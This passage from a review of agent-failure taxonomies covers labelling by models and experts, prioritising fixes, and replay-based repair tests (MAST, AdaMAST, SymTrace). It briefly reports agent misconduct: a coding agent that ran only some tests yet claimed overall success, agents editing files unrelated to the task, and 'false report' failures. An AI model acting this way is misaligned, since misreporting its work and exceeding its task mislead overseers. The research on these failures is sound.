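| With quoted evidence | 0.725 | 0.563 | 0.404 |
| With both | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |

Quoting evidence raised agreement with the experts by 0.04 to 0.10, and combining it with discussion helped much more when several models had to agree. The mixed panel did better than four copies of GPT-5.4 when one model was enough, but worse when two or three had to agree. The advantage over the hand-written list might also depend on how many models must agree, so it would be worth testing with one, two and three.

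For specific categories, the models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. After discussion, kappa between pairs of models was 0.59 to 0.79, while each model's kappa with the experts was 0.30 to 0.33. Discussion had raised the models' agreement with each other, and converting AdaMAST's categories into TRAIL's probably lost some real matches with the experts. Even so, a team that measured only agreement between models would have badly overestimated how well the models' labels matched human ones.

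### Dividing the work between people and models

Several studies use disagreement between models to decide what people should review. For *ReCast*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked the step that had caused the failure in 1,496 traces. All the valid answers matched in 766 traces and two of three matched in another 346. The researchers accepted those labels, and people reviewed the remaining 384 traces. This cut the human work by about three-quarters, but a mistake that two models shared would have entered the data without human review.

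Dropping the disagreements is worse for a team that wants to know how common each failure is, because it removes the hard cases. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) kept a failure category only if two judges agreed on it. The paper notes that its 139 remaining cases are not an estimate of how often any behaviour occurs.

A booking team could divide the work as follows:

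| Cases | Who labels them |
|---|---|
| Timeouts, identical retries, missing files | A program, with occasional human checks |
| Categories on which the model has matched people well | Two models, with people checking a random sample |
| Cases on which the models disagree | People |
| Categories on which the model has matched people poorly | People |
| Severe failures, and failures that fit no category | People, whatever the models answered |

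Suppose two models label 1,000 failed traces and agree on 700. People label the other 300, plus a random 100 of the 700, without seeing the models' answers. If they choose a different label for 8 of the 100, about 56 of the 700 shared labels are probably wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 105. The team can then decide whether that error rate is acceptable or people should label more of the 700. Showing people the models' labels first would be faster, but they might accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves.

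A random sample of 100 traces will contain few examples of a rare failure, so important categories need their own check. Suppose the models flag a false report in 60 of 1,000 traces, and people confirm 48 of them. People also read a random 200 of the 940 unflagged traces and find 4 false reports. That suggests the models missed about 19 cases among the 940 (95% interval 7 to 47), so they found 48 of roughly 67, or about 72%. Checking only the flagged traces would have revealed the 12 false alarms but none of the missed cases.

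The team has to repeat these checks when it replaces a model, and also when the provider changes the model without changing its name. Shi and colleagues note that some model names, including those of preview versions, don't refer to one fixed model. A team should use a fixed version where it can, and otherwise rerun the anchor set every month or so.

Before switching models, the team should run both on the same anchor traces and compare their labels with the human labels. An equal score isn't enough to continue an existing trend line, because the models may be wrong on different traces. If the old model is wrong on 30 of 200 traces and the new one on 28, they could disagree on as many as 58. The team should check how many traces enter and leave each category, as it would for a change of human reviewers. It should also have people label a fresh sample from the current agent, since the anchor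 set contains only older failures.

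## Whether the categories guide fixes

A category that reviewers apply consistently may still not help anyone fix the agent. To be useful, it has to identify a component that someone can change, indicate which change will work, and let the team check afterwards whether the failure has become rarer. "Wrong argument" does this fairly well for the booking agent, because it points to the tool's documentation and the harness's checks, suggests that a clearer error message would help, and gives the team something to count again next month. "Poor reasoning" doesn't identify anything more specific than the whole model, and it would justify almost any edit to the prompt.

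### When wrong labels put the wrong problem first

Suppose that of an agent's last 100 failures, 50 are type A, 30 are type B and 20 are type C. Reviewers label the B and C failures correctly but label 30% of the A failures as B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Failures as labelled | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| As labelled, after a complete fix for B | 35 | 15 | 20 |

The team sees 45 failures labeled B, so it works on B first. Fixing B completely prevents 30 failures, but fixing A completely would have prevented 50. The engineer working on B also spends a third of their reading time on traces that belong to A.

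The last row shows a second problem. The fix removed every true B failure, but 15 mislabelled A failures remain under B, so it appears to have removed only two-thirds of the B failures. The team may keep adjusting a fix that needs no more work.

A good agreement score wouldn't rule this out. The labels match the true types in 85 of 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.77. The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. B's count passes A's once reviewers label more than 20% of A as B. If they also labeled 30% of B as A, they would make more mistakes, but the counts would be 44 for A and 36 for B, and the team would still start with A. Before starting work on B, an engineer could reread 15 of its 45 failures, chosen at random, and would expect to find about five that belong to A.

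Even when the counts are correct, the order of fixes should also depend on how easy each type of failure is to prevent. If there are 50 failures of type A and 30 of type B, and the best available fixes would prevent 20% of A and 80% of B, then fixing A prevents 10 failures and fixing B prevents 24, so B should come first.

Some failures also matter less to the outcome than others. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* reports how often each AdaMAST category appeared in 150 runs of a coding agent, 34% of which failed. The agent ran only some of the tests and reported overall success in 61 runs, 25 of which failed. It changed files unrelated to the task in only 12 runs, but 11 of those failed. Runs without the first label failed about 29% of the time, as did runs without the second. Ranking the categories by frequency would put the first far ahead, even though each label goes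 with about seven more failures than that rate would predict. These associations come from one set of runs, and hard tasks may cause both the labeled behavior and the failure, so they are a reason to investigate the rarer category but don't prove that fixing it would help.

### The changes to ChatDev

The best-known evidence that a taxonomy can guide fixes comes from Cemri and colleagues, who used MAST to choose two changes to ChatDev, which simulates a software company. They had noticed that the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before the two had covered all the requirements. MAST classes this as disobeying the assigned role.

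The first change to ChatDev revised the prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and the agents that check the work had instructions to look for edge cases specific to the task. The second changed the workflow, which had gone through its stages once. It now looped until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or it reached a maximum number of rounds.

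| Version of ChatDev | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points are three and five more tasks out of 32. Even if the new workflow solved every task the original did plus five more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. The gains on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, were much smaller, partly because the original workflow left little room for improvement.

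It is also unclear which part of each change helped. The first change combined a rule about ending conversations with better instructions for checking, and these address different MAST categories. The paper's main text attributes the 15.6 points to a new check against the task's overall objective, while its appendix describes the loop. No comparison group of engineers read the same traces without MAST. The result therefore shows that people who used the taxonomy found changes that probably helped, but not that the taxonomy led them to those changes.

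Disobeying the assigned role makes up only 1.5% of the labels in MAST's largest collection, so a team that addressed failures from most to least common would have reached it near the end.

Cemri and colleagues also tried two changes to a mathematics system built with AG2, on 200 problems with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a new prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new arrangement with separate agents for solving, coding and verifying reached 85.50%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, the new prompt raised accuracy from 84.25% to 89.00%, and the new arrangement raised it to 88.83%. Using separate agents to address weak verification therefore helped GPT-4o but did little for GPT-4, a difference that could not have been predicted from the labels on the original failures alone.

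The researchers then labelled the failures again with their language-model annotator. They report that failures fell across MAST's categories after they changed the prompts and after they changed the arrangement of agents, with the new arrangement producing the larger drop in both systems. On AG2, however, accuracy was at least as high with the new prompt as with the new arrangement. A team should report changes in both labelled failures and completed tasks, because they are different results.

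They can differ partly because many labelled failures don't stop a run from succeeding. When the annotator labelled ChatDev runs without knowing their outcomes, it found incorrect verification in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. It found that agents didn't recognise when to stop in 10% of failed runs and in no successful ones. Eliminating incorrect verification might do little for the success rate, though it could still matter to a team that relies on the verifier to catch rarer mistakes.

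### AdaMAST's categories as feedback

A taxonomy can also guide repairs that a model makes. In one set of experiments with AdaMAST, a search program repeatedly rewrote an agent system's code and kept the versions that scored well. One search received the usual free-text comments from a language model, while the other received AdaMAST's categories for the failed runs, with quotations from the traces.

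| Benchmark | Problems | Before the search | Free-text feedback | AdaMAST feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

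AdaMAST's feedback did better in all five rows. The first two rows come from a single search each, and the other three are averages of two to five searches on small sets of problems, so the improvement across all five is more convincing than any single gain. On OlympiadBench, a third search guided by MAST's general list reached 89.5%, between the results of the other two.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, because the free-text comments were about the previous version's score, while AdaMAST's feedback also drew on the traces. A smaller experiment on TheoremQA gave the search the same evidence in three forms. Over three searches, accuracy averaged 56.7% with categories, 61.1% with a prose summary and 56.7% with raw trace extracts. These differences are within the variation between searches. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* therefore argues that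 the benefit comes from working out the categories once and reusing them, not from presenting feedback as a list of codes. The experiments show that the categories can be reused for several purposes, but don't test whether this takes fewer resources overall than writing a fresh summary each time.

Categories can also help while an agent is working. In a test with the coding agent SWE-agent, each version with feedback paused at the same three points to review its recent work. The agent solved 25 of 50 tasks (50%) without any review, 30 (60%) with free-text reflection, 34 (68%) with MAST's general list and 35 (70%) with AdaMAST's list. The difference between the two lists is one task in a single run. Claude Code, another coding agent, solved an average of 64.0% of tasks without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST over three runs of 50 tasks. A team that already has a reasonable general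 list may therefore gain little at run time from building its own.

A test on 133 questions about documents came closer to isolating the effect of the categories. Both versions of the agent paused to review and repair their work, but only one had AdaMAST's categories. That version answered 69 questions correctly, and the other answered 59 (p ≈ 0.10).

If the content of the categories matters, categories from a different kind of work should give worse results. The researchers tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the search reached 37.8% with categories drawn from the same kind of work, 35.6% with categories from mathematics and 33.3% with categories from competitive programming. The largest gap is less than two questions out of 40. In another experiment, a model chose the best of five attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. For one agent, it chose a successful attempt 73.0% of the time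 with the matching categories and 74.2% with categories from olympiad mathematics. This supports the paper's conclusion that most of the useful signal in that setting came from general features such as error counts.

AdaMAST's results also show that one kind of failure can disappear after a change while another grows or appears. SWE-agent's most common main failure, leaving stray material in its code changes, fell from 13 cases without review to none with AdaMAST's list. The next most common, relying on improvised checks, rose from 12 cases to 14. On OlympiadBench, the system found with free-text feedback gave 17 answers in the wrong format, while the one found with AdaMAST's feedback gave none. But in eight cases the AdaMAST system's checker produced a wrong final answer, which happened in none of the other systems. A team that counted only the category it had tried to fix would miss this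 new failure.

### Why a successful rerun doesn't confirm the diagnosis

An engineer who changes the booking agent's prompt, reruns the failed task and gets a reservation can't be sure the diagnosis was right. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the second run might have succeeded without the change. Luan and colleagues measured how much this matters with a tool called SymTrace and the 536 failed traces in SymFail.

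They first took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. An engineer who had made a harmless change between the first run and the second could easily have blamed that change for the failure.

Failures also changed from run to run. When the researchers reran failed tasks from the beginning without changing anything, the original failure recurred in 68% of attempts, according to a language model that compared the traces. In most of the other 32%, the system apparently failed in some other way, since plain reruns solved only 6.9% of the tasks even with three tries each. A team that judges a change by how often a failure disappears therefore also needs to measure how often it disappears in unchanged reruns.

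A rerun can even succeed with the original fault still present. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. In a plain rerun, they answered 30% and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The checker accepted the answer as correct. The agents still couldn't read the records, so they would probably fail on a similar question about another city.

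SymTrace removes some of this randomness by replaying the first part of a run. It records every request to a model or tool, along with the response. To replay the run, it restarts the system, checks that each new request matches the recorded one, and returns the recorded response. At a chosen step, it stops replaying, inserts a repair instruction, and lets the system continue live. The events before that step are the same as in the failed run, so they can't explain a different outcome.

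The researchers used this to test a targeted repair. Software rules and a language model checked each step for SymFail's four symptoms, such as stalled progress or an unresolved error. At the first step that looked suspicious enough, SymTrace sent the agent a message that listed the symptoms found, quoted the evidence and prompted the agent to reconsider.

| Method | Tries per failure | Failures repaired |
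|---|---|---|
| Replay to the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with general criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with symptoms and evidence | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method repaired 108 of the 536 failures in one try each, and it did best on all three agent systems. The most informative comparison is with intervening at a random step, because both methods replayed part of the run and intervened once, so replaying alone doesn't account for the gain.

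The experiment doesn't show how much the category contributed. The targeted method differed from the random one in where it intervened, in naming a symptom and in quoting evidence, and the researchers didn't test these differences separately. The experiment also used automatic labels, not the human ones in SymFail, so it doesn't show that more accurate labels would lead to more repairs.

The low score for whole-run retries also needs caution. Plain reruns of 536 tasks required more than 1,500 attempts, since each unsuccessful task was tried three times, but the paper records only 1,021 model calls for them. Either some calls were not logged or many attempts ended before the agents did much work. The prompt for these reruns also called for only a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from looking for it. If so, 6.9% underestimates what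 an ordinary retry can achieve.

### A controlled test of a category

A team can test whether a category predicts the right fix by replaying the same failures with that category's fix, with another category's fix, and with no fix. Suppose the booking team has 200 failures labelled "wrong argument". It replays each one to just after the first failed call, then continues in three ways. In the first, the tool's error message names the field that was wrong. In the second, the harness stops the agent after two identical calls, which is the team's fix for repetition. In the third, the team changes nothing.

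| Possible result | No fix | Repetition's fix | Wrong argument's fix | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12% | 35% | The category may predict the remedy |
| Second | 10% | 33% | 35% | Either change helps, so the label adds little |
| Third | 10% | 11% | 12% | The label is wrong or its fix is poor |

Each percentage is the share of replays that end with a correct reservation. Without the middle condition, the first two results would look the same, and the team would credit the category in both.

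Even the first result could also occur because clear error messages help with every kind of failure, so the team should run the same test on failures labelled "repetition". If the retry limit works better there and the error message works better on wrong arguments, the labels help engineers choose a fix. If the error message works better in both groups, the team should simply improve its error messages.

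Each condition needs repeated replays, because the agent can still vary after the replayed part. Reviewers of the new traces shouldn't know which fix was in place. The team also has to restore the reservation database before each replay, because returning a recorded "success" to an agent doesn't recreate what the original call wrote, as Luan and colleagues point out. If each condition uses different failures, the team would need about 200 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%. Using the same failures in every condition usually reduces that number.

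None of the experiments on ChatDev, AdaMAST or SymTrace included all of these conditions. Cemri and colleagues compared a fix with no fix. The AdaMAST experiments tested whole lists of categories from the wrong kind of work, but not the wrong category for a known failure. Luan and colleagues gave general advice at random steps. Ji and colleagues found that an agent benefits more from past lessons chosen by narrow labels. This is perhaps the closest to evidence that specific categories help in choosing better fixes, but they too compared better and worse ways of choosing advice, not the right and wrong fix for each failure.

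Replays also test only whether a change would have rescued old runs. Once the team adopts a fix, it should randomly assign new bookings to the old and new versions of the agent for a while and compare how often each failure occurs. Showing that a failure has fallen from 6% of runs to 3% takes about 750 runs of each version. Labelling that many runs for one fix is a lot of work, so most teams will have to reserve this test for common or serious failures.

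### Defect triggers and hospital recommendations

Software engineers have used defect categories to choose process changes for much longer, though often without testing the changes afterwards. *Test and Development Process Retrospective* (Chillarege and Prasad, 2002) examined why testing had been slow for a large business application. It classified about 1,000 defects by trigger, which is Orthogonal Defect Classification's term for the condition that exposed a defect.

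More than half of the defects had the trigger "coverage", meaning a tester found them through straightforward use of a single function. Programmers could have found many of these earlier by inspecting the code or testing each part on its own. Such defects also hold up other work. If the program can't create a customer record, for example, nobody can test editing or deleting one. In the first 40 days, up to 70% of defects were serious enough to stop further testing until someone fixed them.

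Chillarege and Prasad concluded that the testers weren't solely responsible for the delay and that the team should improve its code inspections. Few defects had triggers associated with faulty design, which they took as a sign that the earlier design reviews had worked. They suggested that halving the testing time was realistic.

This is a good example of a category that points to something a team can change. Managers had suspected the testers, but the trigger counts pointed to an earlier stage. The explanation relies on coverage defects and defects that stopped testing both being common in the same period. The paper doesn't show how many defects were of both kinds, and it acknowledges that late code deliveries could have played a part. The diagnosis is plausible, but the predicted benefit is untested because the paper reports no later release in which the team improved inspections and testing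 became faster.

Hospital investigations show that people can identify causes and still recommend weak remedies. Bowditch and colleagues classified the recommendations in their 300 Australian investigations by how likely they were to work. A strong recommendation makes the system depend less on people's behaviour, for example by altering an electronic form so that only a senior doctor can change the criteria for an emergency call. Reviewing a policy is a medium recommendation, and training staff or sharing lessons is a weak one. Only 6% of the classifications were strong, 51% were medium and 43% were weak. For contributing factors, 47% of the classifications concerned people, such as staff decisions and communication within teams, and 19% concerned the organisation.

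The researchers argue that investigators who focus on individuals make weaker recommendations. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they compared the overall distributions of factors and recommendations without checking whether each recommendation addressed a factor from its own investigation. Some recommendations had no listed factor to address, since 41 of the 70 investigations that listed no contributing factors still made recommendations. "Strong" is also a judgement about a type of remedy, not a measurement of whether it prevented harm in these hospitals.

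A small comparison suggests that classifying causes with less focus on individuals doesn't automatically lead to better fixes. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before an English mental health trust replaced root cause analysis with an approach that looks at the whole system of care, and seven from after. Recommendations shifted from factors in individual tasks toward organisational ones, but most still fell into the weakest group, administrative controls such as procedures and reminders.

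Part of the reason may be that investigators give little attention to the last step, making recommendations. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023) describes this step as a black box, and *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (2014) cites evidence that investigators spend surprisingly little time on it compared with the rest of their work. An agent team could require anyone proposing a fix to name the failures it addresses, the component it changes and the result that would show it hadn't worked.

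By analogy, the hospital ranking of remedies may apply to agents too. Telling the booking agent to check reservations resembles staff training, while a harness that blocks any confirmation without a reservation number resembles the altered form. The evidence from agents is mixed. The workflow change did better than the new prompts in ChatDev, but the new prompt did better in AG2 with GPT-4.

### Symptoms or causes

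A category can describe a symptom visible in the trace, such as an identical call repeated five times, or its cause. Reviewers usually find it harder to agree on causes, as In and colleagues' specialists showed, though SymFail's reviewers also often disagreed about one symptom, repeated or stalled progress.

The case for causal categories is that the same symptom can need different repairs depending on its cause. Cemri and colleagues give the example of an agent that lacks information it needs. If another agent withheld the information, a developer could change what agents must include in their messages. If the agent received it but ignored it, the developer could change how the agent uses messages. The system may also have dropped it from the conversation history, in which case the developer could change how messages are stored. The label "missing information" doesn't distinguish these cases.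 The argument is sound, but nobody has shown experimentally that developers choose better repairs when given causal labels than when given symptoms and the trace.

The SymTrace results show that knowing the symptoms can be enough to rescue some runs. Luan and colleagues explicitly treat their categories as signals for intervention, not as root causes. An agent that learns it has repeated a failed call can look at the error and work out the cause. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know the cause already, because a permanent change has to be made to a specific part of the system.

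A team can get some of the benefits of labeling both symptoms and causes by looking for causes across many labels at once, as Chillarege and Prasad did with triggers. It can label symptoms in every trace and investigate causes in a sample from the categories it is considering fixing.

The booking team, for example, might draw 30 repetition episodes at random and replay each with a clearer error message. Suppose 18 then end with a correct reservation, compared with 3 when replayed unchanged. The team can estimate that about 60% of such episodes would succeed with the new message (95% interval 42% to 75%), including roughly 10 percentage points that would have succeeded anyway. It can then replay the other 12 with a different change, such as corrected documentation. The engineers learn which component to change without reviewers having to agree on what the agent misunderstood.
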